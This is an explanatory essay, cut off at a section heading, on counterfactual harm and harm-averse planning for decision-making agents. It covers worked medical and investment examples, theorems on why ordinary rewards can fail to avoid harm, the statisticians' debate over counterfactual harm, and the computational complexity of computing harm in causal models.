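# The computational cost of harm-averse planning, and which approximations keep it safe

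## What does a harm-averse agent have to compute?

A harm-averse agent is a human or artificial decision-maker that counts making someone worse off against an action, in addition to whatever value it puts on the final outcome. Medical ethics has long had the rule "first, do no harm", and a court must establish that significant harm occurred before it finds negligence. An AI system that recommends drug doses or manages someone's savings needs a more exact definition of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) provides a formula that much of the later work uses or disputes. It starts from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it.

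To apply this account, an agent has to compare what its action causes with what would otherwise have happened to the same person in the same situation. Nobody observes that alternative, so the agent must infer it, and this inference accounts for most of the computation in harm-averse planning.

Richens and colleagues open with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a system that compares only survival rates has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills no one. Putting that preference into an objective function requires a model of why patients live or die.

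### Causal models and the three steps of a counterfactual

The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of one equation for each variable and a probability distribution over noise. Each equation has the form $x_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, e_i)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of the variable and $e_i$ for a random noise term. The noise is the only source of randomness, so one setting $e$ of all the noise terms determines every other variable. It therefore fully describes one patient, including whatever no doctor can see. To represent an action, the modeller replaces the equation for the action variable with a constant. The outcome under action $a$ in situation $e$ is then $Y_a(e)$, and the counterfactual outcome under a different action $a'$ with the same noise is $Y_{a'}(e)$.

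Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give a small medical example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a drug, resistant patients always survive and the others always die. Without it, survival depends on a chance factor that 70% of patients have. Resistant patients live if they have the factor, and non-resistant patients live if they lack it. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly based on a symptom that only resistant patients show. The question is whether the drug would have saved a patient who did not get it and died.

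The calculation has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the noise from what happened. The model has four yes-or-no noise variables, which give sixteen possible settings, and four of these fit an untreated patient who died. Those four have a total probability of 0.483, and the two that describe resistant patients have a total of 0.0105, so the chance that this patient was resistant is 0.0105/0.483, or about 2%. The second step, intervention, replaces the prescribing equation with "gets the drug". The third, prediction, runs the altered equations on the updated noise. Only a resistant patient survives the drug, so the chance that this patient would have survived with it is also about 2%.

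If doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive. Of the patients who died without it, only 2% would have survived if they had received it. The figures differ because of abduction, the step that treats a patient's death as evidence about what sort of patient they were. No experiment could check the 2% directly, because nobody can bring the dead patients back and give them the drug.

### Harm, benefit and the penalty

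Harm needs a point of comparison. Richens and colleagues call it the default action, written $\bar a$; it may be no treatment, a placebo or standard clinical practice. Let $x$ be the context that the agent knows before it acts, such as a medical history, and let $U$ be the utility of the person whom the action affects. The counterfactual harm of action $a$, given that outcome $y$ followed, is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

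To compute harm, $h$, the agent finds the utility lost relative to each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have produced for this same person, counts zero wherever the person ended up better off, and averages the results. Benefit, $b$, is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. To get the expected harm of an action not yet taken, the agent averages $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

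Researchers measure harm in different ways. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the harm rate, the share of people who end up worse off, from the harm value, the expected size of their loss. The formula above gives the harm value. The two are equal if the only outcomes are death and survival, worth 0 and 1. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the same comparison with a baseline decision to define the harm an AI system itself expects its decisions to cause.

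Expected utility splits neatly into these parts:

$$E[U\mid a,x]-E[U\mid\bar a,x]=E[b\mid a,x]-E[h\mid a,x].$$

For any two numbers $u$ and $v$, $\max\{0,u-v\}-\max\{0,v-u\}=u-v$, so benefit minus harm equals the difference in utility in every case. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. An agent maximising expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

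Harm aversion changes that exchange rate. The agent maximises the harm-penalised utility

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y),$$

whose expected value is $E[U\mid\bar a,x]+E[b\mid a,x]-(1+\lambda)E[h\mid a,x]$. The number $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. Compared with itself the default does no harm and no good, so its score is plain $E[U\mid\bar a,x]$, and an agent that could have taken the default will pick another action only if that action's expected benefit is at least $1+\lambda$ times its expected harm. This harm–benefit guarantee is the main practical attraction of the scheme, and it depends on the agent having the harm right. Richens and colleagues also proved that no ordinary reward function, scoring only actions and outcomes, avoids needless harm in every environment.

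The penalty's effect depends on the case. Richens and colleagues tested it on a dose–response model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Harm rises steeply near the most effective dose, and a lower dose that reduces the treatment effect by 2% cuts expected harm by 90%.

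### The two treatments, worked through

Richens and colleagues model the two treatments with three independent binary noise variables, which give eight kinds of patient. Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment. Treatment 1 has no effect on the 40% who are resistant to it, and treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic to it, whether or not they are robust.

| Robust | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Patients per 100 | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
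|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 24 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | lives | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | lives | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |

The columns add up to 50 survivors without treatment and 80 with either drug. Treatment 1 saves 30 patients who would have died and kills no one who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40, but 10 patients who would have recovered on their own die of the allergy. Another 10 die on treatment 2 who would have died anyway. In units of utility, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so the net gain is 0.3 for both.

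The expected harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and $0.8-0.1\lambda$ for treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. If the hospital has run out of treatment 1, the alternative is to leave the patient untreated, which scores 0.5. The agent will still use treatment 2 as long as $\lambda$ is no more than 3, because the treatment's benefit is four times its harm. A harm-averse agent can therefore choose a harmful action when the benefit is large enough relative to the harm.

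All of these figures take "no treatment" as the default. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1. A doctor who does nothing then causes an expected harm of 0.3, and the harm of treatment 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.16. A passer-by with no duty of care still causes no harm by doing nothing, because their default is no treatment. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and leave it to whoever asks the question, just as the designers of a drug trial choose its control group. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action.

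*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) criticizes this freedom using an example about latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with a less resistant form. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that updates its standard of care by such pairwise comparisons can therefore end up with a treatment that is worse, by the same test, than the one it started with.

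The cycle appears because the default changes between comparisons and because the test counts how many patients lose but ignores how much they lose. With a fixed default, harm-penalised utility gives each action a single number, so the ranking can't cycle. However, the three options have equal expected utility on Sawant and Stensrud's scale, so expected benefit equals expected harm in every pairing, and an agent with any positive $\lambda$ stays with whichever default it started from. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a drop in expected utility, which needs no counterfactuals. This definition removes the cycle, but it also treats treatments 1 and 2 as equivalent.

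### What outcome statistics leave open

The eight-row table came from a model with known equations. A hospital with excellent trial data would know only that half of untreated patients survive, and that 80% of patients on either drug do. It would not know the coupling, which is the joint distribution of the outcomes of two actions in the same situation. Let $h$ be the share of patients who would live untreated but die on a given drug. Once $h$ is known, the survival rates determine the rest of the coupling between no treatment and that drug.

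| | Lives on the drug | Dies on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | $0.5-h$ | $h$ |
| Dies untreated | $0.3+h$ | $0.2-h$ |

No share can be negative, so $h$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range fits the data. In general, with $Y_0$ for the untreated outcome and 1 for survival,

$$\max\{0,\,P(Y_0=1)-P(Y_a=1)\}\;\le\;P(Y_0=1,Y_a=0)\;\le\;\min\{P(Y_0=1),\,P(Y_a=0)\}.$$

Treatments 1 and 2 have the same interval because their survival rates are equal. Treatment 1's harm is at the bottom of the interval, and treatment 2's is in the middle, at $0.5\times0.2$, because in the model robust and frail patients are equally likely to have the allergic reaction. Harm would reach the top, $h=0.2$, if all the patients who die on the drug would have lived without it.

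Kallus, in *What's the Harm?* (2022), proved that these limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. A bigger or cleaner trial would not narrow them, because randomisation gives no information about the joint distribution, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out. The same paper notes that only extreme patterns of response reach the end points. The lower limit can be above zero. In a made-up example with three grades of outcome, *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives that between 40% and 70% of people do worse under treatment.

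The benefit in the small table is $0.3+h$, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for every coupling. An agent maximising expected utility can therefore ignore the coupling, but a harm-averse agent's choice depends on it. If $h=0$, the harm-averse agent treats the patient at any $\lambda$; if $h=0.2$, the ratio of benefit to harm is 2.5, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1.5 would withhold the drug. The aripiprazole result also depends on a coupling. In the dose–response model, a patient has the same residual noise at every dose, so the noise cancels when the agent compares doses. If the noise were independent from dose to dose, the trial averages would look the same but the expected harm would be larger.

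Bareinboim and colleagues proved that experimental data almost never settle every counterfactual. In their causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which the data do so form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. They also observe that no amount of computing power would let an agent that knows only experimental results work out the counterfactuals those results leave unsettled. More data of the same kind would not help either.

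The hospital can, however, calculate the harm without a coupling assumption if it can test for the allergy. Half of allergic patients survive untreated and none survive treatment 2, so the lower and upper limits on their harm are both 0.5. Treatment 2 kills none of the other patients, so both limits are 0 for them. Allergic patients are a fifth of the total, so the overall harm is exactly 0.1.

### Before the act and after the outcome

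An agent choosing an action needs to know the expected harm, while a safety investigator, or the agent reviewing its own action, needs to know how much harm the action did given the outcome. In the treatment example, a patient who took treatment 2 and died would have lived untreated with probability 0.1/0.2, or one half. For a patient who took treatment 1 and died, that probability is zero. If only the survival rates are known, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1 for either patient, because $h$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the fraction of patients who die.

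The two judgements use the same model but take different amounts of work. For the expected harm, averaging over outcomes undoes the conditioning on the outcome, and what remains is

$$E[h\mid a,x]=\sum_e P(e\mid x)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a}(e))-U(a,x,Y_a(e))\}.$$

To estimate harm before acting, an agent that can sample noise from $P(e\mid x)$ runs its equations twice on each sample, once with the action and once with the default, and averages the losses. In the setting that Richens and colleagues use, which has no hidden common causes, the context gives no information about the noise behind the outcome, so conditioning on $x$ requires no extra computation. Judging harm after the fact requires noise from $P(e\mid a,x,y)$ instead, so the agent has to perform abduction, which means finding the noise settings that fit what happened. If the outcome was a one-in-a-million accident, blind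 sampling finds a fitting setting about once in a million draws. An agent that acts many times can face both tasks at once, since the result of one step may be evidence about the noise that affects the next.

### How to measure the cost

Both calculations are sums over noise settings. The treatment example has eight settings, the drug example has sixteen, and a model with $n$ yes-or-no noise variables has $2^n$. Listing them all soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows, so we need to know whether a faster method exists. Computer scientists approach this question by sorting problems into complexity classes.

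P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. #P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting such solutions. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of the candidates are solutions, which include deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is like NP, except that the solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time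 to check.

P, NP, PP, PSPACE and NEXP are classes of yes-or-no problems, each containing the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time method. NP-hard and #P-hard problems have none unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

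Older papers often take "NP-hard" to mean "takes exponential time". That reading depended on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm counts solutions as well as deciding whether any exist. Its running time, given in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, is $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another method that also counts solutions. The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than $n$, so the running time is still far from polynomial.

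## Can the agent avoid the cost by using an ordinary reward?

An ordinary reward is a number $J(a,x,y)$ that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. An agent can estimate its average from records of what happened, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. If some reward of this kind kept the agent from doing needless harm, the agent wouldn't need counterfactual inference.

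In a single, unchanging environment, an ordinary reward can account for harm. Once the causal model is fixed, the harm $h(a,x,y)$ is a function of action, context and outcome, so a designer who knows the model can compute it in advance and give the agent the reward $J=U-\lambda h$. For the two treatments, the designer only needs to score a death on treatment 2 slightly lower than a death on treatment 1. Clinicians who understand why patients die could supply the same correction through their feedback. In both cases, people have done the counterfactual reasoning for the agent. The reward can become wrong when the environment changes, because the stored values of $h$ describe the old environment.

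### What the theorems say

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful whenever treatment 1 is available. An objective fails their test in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

Harm-penalised utility passes in every environment, for any $\lambda>0$ (their Theorem 2). To prove this, suppose the action with the highest $E[U]-\lambda E[h]$ were strictly harmful. Some other action would then have at least as much utility and less harm, so its score would be higher, which is a contradiction.

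Theorem 3 shows that an agent maximising plain expected utility may take a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise. The theorem assumes that outcomes matter to the person: given the default and one other action, the best outcome under each must be better than the worst outcome under the other. This excludes, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. The proof picks outcome probabilities that give the two actions equal expected utility, and a coupling under which the other action makes some people worse off. The default does no harm compared with itself, so the other action is strictly harmful, but the agent is indifferent between them and may take it. The failure needs an exact tie, because such an agent can take a strictly harmful action only if a less harmful one has the same expected utility.

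Theorem 4 extends the result to every ordinary reward, as the two treatments show. Suppose that in one hospital, as described earlier, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 kills 10 patients in 100 who would have recovered untreated. In a second hospital the drugs' mechanisms are swapped, so treatment 1 is the one that kills. Survival is 50% untreated and 80% on either drug in both hospitals. The average reward for drug $a$ is therefore $0.8\,J(a,1)+0.2\,J(a,0)$ in both, and any given reward ranks the drugs the same way in each. A reward that ranks treatment 1 higher leads the agent to choose the harmful drug in the second hospital, and one that ranks treatment 2 higher does so in the first. If the two rank equally, the agent may choose the harmful drug in either hospital. Retraining in the second hospital doesn't help, because its data follow the same distribution as the first hospital's.

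The general proof builds such pairs of environments for any reward. It starts from a model where outcomes under different actions are independent. For no treatment and one of the drugs, independence gives a harm of $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. The proof then adds $\delta$ to the probability of each case in which the two outcomes agree and subtracts $\delta$ from each case in which they differ. The survival rates stay the same, but the harm becomes $0.1-\delta$. Varying $\delta$ from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ covers the whole range of harm that the survival rates allow. If two actions start with equal harm, such a shift can make either one more harmful. If they start with unequal harm, the proof first mixes the more harmful one at random with the default action until their harms are equal.

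The proof also limits the agent to two options and excludes the default. This restriction is necessary because a reward given only for taking the default never leads to a strictly harmful action, since no alternative has less harm than zero. But that reward is useless for choosing a treatment. If the agent can also choose "no treatment" in the two hospitals, any reward will lead it either to choose the wrong drug in one of them or to leave patients untreated in both, which would mean 30 more deaths in every 100 patients.

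Theorem 4 is an existence result. It does not establish how often such changes happen, or that a particular reward fails in a particular environment. A reward tuned to the first hospital keeps working there as long as the drugs act the same way. The theorem concerns changes that give no warning, but many real changes, such as an influx of allergic patients, would also alter the survival rates and so give the designer some warning.

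Those changes are a problem for the harm-averse agent too. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent knows the causal model of its current environment. If it moves to the second hospital with the first hospital's model, it will compute the old harms and choose the wrong drug, and no amount of survival data will correct it. The advantage of harm-penalised utility is that the objective can stay the same when the model changes, but somebody still has to find out that the model has changed, for example from allergy tests or knowledge of how the drugs work.

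### Can risk aversion stand in for harm aversion?

Richens and colleagues test whether general caution is enough to avoid harm, using the example of an investor, Alice, who has put \$80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any $K$ from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back her \$80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

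An agent that maximises expected return chooses $K=20$, so if Alice would have lost \$100 she now loses \$2,000. A risk-averse agent subtracts $\kappa$ times the variance from the expected return. Its best multiple is $K=1/(200\kappa)$, up to the limit of 20, and below that limit multiplying scores $1/(4\kappa)$. The trade scores $110-10{,}000\kappa$ and cancelling scores 80. The agent therefore multiplies the investment when $\kappa$ is below 0.003125 and cancels it when $\kappa$ is higher. It never makes the trade, although the trade would leave Alice \$10 better off whatever the market did, because it penalises the trade for the variance of her original investment, which it did not cause. Cancelling removes the variance but has an expected harm of about \$51, because the investment would often have returned more than \$80.

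The harm-averse agent never cancels. It makes the trade if $\lambda$ is above about 11.9, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20. The threshold is high because each extra multiple brings an expected benefit of \$108 and an expected harm of \$8, a ratio of 13 to 1, so an agent with $\lambda=10$ still multiplies the investment by 20. Harm aversion limits the ratio of harm to benefit, not the size of the loss, so an investor who wants protection from large losses also needs risk aversion.

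In the aripiprazole study the two kinds of caution happen to agree. The model predicts a patient's improvement on a symptom scale from the dose, with random variation that grows as the dose rises. Richens and colleagues take the improvement as the utility and a zero dose as the default. Let $\Delta U$ be the average gain over no drug, $\Delta\sigma$ the difference in the spread of outcomes that dose-dependent noise causes, and $z=\Delta U/|\Delta\sigma|$. Their formula for the expected harm is then equivalent to

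$$E[h\mid a]=|\Delta\sigma|\,\bigl[\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z))\bigr],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With a formula like this, harm costs almost nothing to compute.

With the fitted parameters, the most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day, which gives an average improvement of 10.4 points and an expected harm of only about 0.005 points. Because the expected harm is so small, it takes a $\lambda$ of 100 to bring the dose down to 17.3 mg. That reduction removes about 77% of the harm and less than 1% of the effect. The 90% cut in harm mentioned earlier requires a dose of about 16.3 mg. Both reductions are worthwhile, but they remove very little harm in absolute terms.

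Penalising variance would also lower the dose here, since variance rises with dose. To separate variance from harm, Richens and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of $10-0.5a$ at dose $a$, so that untreated patients vary most. They report that the variance penalty then always selects a dose with less benefit and more harm than 19.3 mg. This does not happen with the fitted parameters, because total variance is still rising at 19.3 mg, so the penalty lowers both the dose and the harm. The reported effect does appear if the added noise is three times as large. The penalty then raises the dose towards 20 mg, which does slightly less good and more harm. Whether variance is a usable proxy for harm can therefore depend on the population, although reversing the penalty's effect here took a fairly large change in the noise.

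### Should harm count separately at all?

The theorems matter only to someone who thinks that a death caused by treatment is worse than a death from the disease. Statisticians have argued about this in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients. Much of the argument is about an invented example in *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022). In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survive a deadly disease with a new drug and 21% survive without it, with the same figures for men and women. After the drug is approved, a survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% survive both in the group that takes the drug and in the group that doesn't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

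In the survey, 70% of men choose the drug and 70% of those survive, so men who choose it and survive make up 49% of all men. In the trial, which assigned the drug at random, 49% of the men who took it survived. The men who would choose the drug account for all of that 49%, so every man who would avoid it would die on it, including the 70% of avoiders who survive without it. Avoiders who survive make up 21% of all men, which matches the survival rate without the drug in the trial, so every man who would choose the drug would die without it. By the same arithmetic, the drug kills no woman who would otherwise have lived.

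| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if everyone gets the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive if nobody gets the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Saved by the drug | 49% | 28% |
| Killed by the drug | 21% | 0% |
| Survive if patients choose for themselves | 70% | 40% |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take the drug without hesitation but a man faces a serious decision. They also give a simpler case, in which a trial finds that 10% of patients die whether or not they take a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They argue that if it also relieves pain, everyone would accept the harmless version, but people who could bear the pain would be afraid to take the other. On this view, a patient has good reason to want to know which drug it is, but a method based only on survival rates cannot distinguish the two.

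Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided", mainly because it can lead to fewer survivors. For men the benefit is 2.33 times the harm, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1.33 withholds the drug if it cannot find out which men would choose it. Then 21% of men survive instead of 49%. No rule using the same information can save more lives than treating everyone, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how a rule that saves fewer could be ethical. Their objection depends on the weight given to harm. By their account, Mueller and Pearl had used a factor of 2 in an earlier, similar argument, which is below 2.33, so the men would still get the drug.

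If a harm-averse agent rejects the action with the highest expected utility, it gives up at most $\lambda$ times the harm it avoids, because otherwise the rejected action would have scored higher. When only survival counts, the extra deaths therefore cannot exceed $\lambda$ times the number of treatment-caused deaths the agent prevents. For the men, someone who defends a high $\lambda$ has to defend accepting 28 extra deaths per 100 in order to avoid killing 21.

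Another objection is that nobody can check the harm figures. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that patients almost never learn whether a treatment saved them, harmed them or made no difference, so a hospital cannot compare two policies by directly observing how much harm each did. They add that doctors can meet the accepted standard of care with a treatment that does as well as the alternative on average, even if it harms some patients, so "do no harm" need not refer to counterfactual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, though most of their practical points favour outcome statistics.

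Survey data can narrow the uncertainty, as the example shows, but only if the people in the survey and the trial are alike. Dawid and Senn doubt that this often holds. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial with two sub-studies that followed nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways at the start, and even those who took the same drug had different results. The exact figures for men also depend on men being implausibly good at avoiding whatever would certainly kill them.

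The two sides agree that when a doctor can ask patients which treatment they would choose, men who want the drug should get it and men who don't should not. Under this policy, 70% survive. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) prove more generally that trial and survey data together establish that a treatment harms someone exactly when the data show that it lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would not. So outcome statistics detect harm in the same cases as a counterfactual analysis does, and they also identify the group at risk. But the proof covers only whether the data show that some harm must exist, not how much, and a harm-averse agent needs the amount. With trial data alone, neither method detects any harm from treatment 1 or treatment 2, although in every 100 patients, treatment 2 kills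 10 who would otherwise have lived.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a more recent reply to Dawid and Senn, derives counterfactual preferences from a set of axioms and concludes that they form a coherent basis for decisions. It argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utility function to adopt, because that choice reflects the decision-makers' ethical judgements and legal duties. If these preferences are coherent, harm aversion is not confused, but the couplings are still unobservable and a high $\lambda$ still leads to more deaths.

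Researchers who accept counterfactuals also disagree about how much harm a treatment causes. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment together, and use a broader definition of causation. They find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues find 0% and 10%. Treatment 1 is still less harmful, but the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

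The agent can use an ordinary reward and skip the counterfactual inference if its designer agrees with Dawid and Senn and so accepts that treatments 1 and 2 are equally good. A designer who prefers treatment 1 because it kills nobody needs a causal model, and must either do the inference when writing the reward or have the agent do it when acting.

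## How hard is it to compute harm when the causal model is known?

An agent that knows every equation in the causal model and the exact distribution of the noise can compute harm without more data. The computation is a sum over settings of the noise variables, and it can take too long when there are many variables. Some models allow shortcuts that skip most of this sum, and the structure of the causal graph largely determines which models do.

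### Harm as a counting problem

No shortcut works for every model unless P equals NP. A short reduction, which turns a problem already known to be hard into a problem about harm, proves this. Take any Boolean formula $F$ with $n$ variables, and let a fair coin decide each variable. Under the default action, patients always live. Under the alternative action, a patient dies exactly when the coins make $F$ true. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, then

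$$E[h\mid a]=P(F\text{ is true})=\frac{\text{number of settings that satisfy }F}{2^n}.$$

For example, let the coins stand for three genetic variants, A, B and C, and let a drug kill the patients for whom "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true. Patients with A die if they also have C, and patients without A die if they have B. The drug kills four of the eight equally likely types of patient, so the expected harm is 0.5. Eight types are easy to list, but 100 variants would give about $10^{30}$ types.

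The model needs one equation for each "and", "or" and "not", so it is about as long as the formula $F$. Multiplying the exact harm by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions to $F$, so computing exact harm is #P-hard. Even deciding whether there is any harm is NP-hard, because the harm is above zero exactly when $F$ has a solution. Random sampling (covered in a later section) can estimate the fraction of settings that cause harm, but it will miss a harm that occurs in one setting out of $2^{100}$.

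An agent that only has to choose an action may not need the exact figure, but choosing can be hard too. We can show this by adding one more fair coin to the model. On heads, the patient dies under the default and lives under the alternative, and on tails, everything works as before. If $p$ is the fraction of settings that satisfy $F$, the alternative has an expected benefit of $1/2$ and an expected harm of $p/2$. An agent with $\lambda=1$ accepts it only if the benefit is at least twice the harm, so only if $p\le 1/2$. The agent therefore has to decide whether more than half of the settings satisfy $F$, which is PP-hard.

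The difficulty comes from computing probabilities rather than counterfactuals. In the first model everyone lives under the default, so the agent knows the counterfactual outcome without calculation. It still has to compute the probability of dying under the alternative, but so does an agent that maximises plain expected utility. The extra-coin model is easy for such an agent because the benefit is never smaller than the harm. But if the extra coin lands heads only a third of the time, the benefit is $1/3$ and the harm is $2p/3$, so the expected-utility maximiser also has to determine whether $p$ exceeds $1/2$.

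Ordinary probabilities are hard to compute in a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents in the graph, which may be its direct causes. Researchers knew this long before anyone defined counterfactual harm. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, lists proofs from 1990 onwards that variants of the task are NP-hard, PP-complete or #P-complete.

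Counterfactuals don't move the problem into a higher complexity class either. For any one setting of the coins, the agent can check whether the patient lives under the default and dies under the alternative by running the equations twice. Expected harm is the fraction of settings that pass this check, just as the death rate under one action is the fraction in which the patient dies. Expected harm given a known outcome is the number of settings that fit the outcome and involve harm, divided by the number that fit the outcome.

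### Two worlds in one network

These reductions describe the worst case. Many models are easier because each variable depends directly on only a few others. For example, 100 yes-or-no variables in a chain, each depending only on the one before, have $2^{100}$ joint settings. But an algorithm can sum out the first variable, keep a small table for the second, and repeat this to the end of the chain without ever needing a table with more than four entries.

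This method is called variable elimination. To plan the eliminations, the algorithm ignores the direction of the arrows and links any two variables that share an effect. Removing a variable then requires a table over that variable and all its remaining neighbours, and links those neighbours to each other. The width of an elimination order is the number of variables in its largest table, minus one. The treewidth $w$ of the network is the smallest width of any order. A chain has treewidth 1. With $n$ variables, elimination takes time proportional to $n\cdot\exp(w)$, so a large model can be easy if its treewidth is small.

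A counterfactual compares what happened with what would have happened, and the usual way to represent both at once is a twin network. Its factual and counterfactual halves share one copy of each noise variable, and each half has its own copy of every other variable. The drug example from the first section has four noise variables and three others (the symptom, the prescription and survival), so its twin network has ten variables. To find the chance that the drug would have saved an untreated patient who died, the agent enters "no drug" and "died" in the factual half. In the counterfactual half, it cuts the arrows into the prescription and sets it to "drug". Ordinary elimination then gives a 2.17% chance of survival in the counterfactual half, so the agent needs no special algorithm for counterfactuals.

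*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) proves that the twin network has treewidth at most $2w+1$, where $w$ is the treewidth of the original network. The proof uses the best elimination order for the original network and removes each variable's duplicate immediately after the variable itself. Each table in the twin network then covers at most the variables of one original table and their duplicates. The largest original table has $w+1$ variables, so the largest twin table has at most $2(w+1)$, which gives a width of at most $2w+1$.

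With $w=10$ and yes-or-no variables, the largest table has $2^{11}=2{,}048$ entries for an ordinary query and at most $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, for a counterfactual one. The computing time is at most roughly squared, so inference that takes polynomial time in the original model still takes polynomial time in the twin. But it can need too much memory in practice. At eight bytes an entry, the counterfactual table for $w=10$ takes up at most 34 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. At $w=20$, the ordinary table takes up 17 megabytes and the counterfactual one could take up 35 terabytes.

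The bound can't be much lower in general. Han and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found one with treewidth 2 whose twin has treewidth 4, one less than the bound. But a particular query often takes less computation, because variables that the action cannot affect have the same value in both worlds and don't need duplicates. In the drug example, the symptom comes before the prescription, so it needs only one copy. If the action can affect only four of the eleven variables in the largest table, the twin table has 15 variables and about 33,000 entries instead of 4.2 million.

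To compute harm, the agent uses one half of the twin network for the action and the other for the default. In Han and colleagues' construction, one table can hold both the outcome and its duplicate, so the agent can obtain the coupling from it and average the losses. An agent with several candidate actions can build a separate twin network for each, so the width doesn't grow with the number of actions. Some questions need more than two worlds. In Han and colleagues' example, an engineer tests a faulty circuit on two inputs and then predicts its behaviour on a third. With $N$ worlds the treewidth is at most $N(w+1)-1$, so each extra world can multiply the size of the largest table by $2^{w+1}$.

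### Causal treewidth

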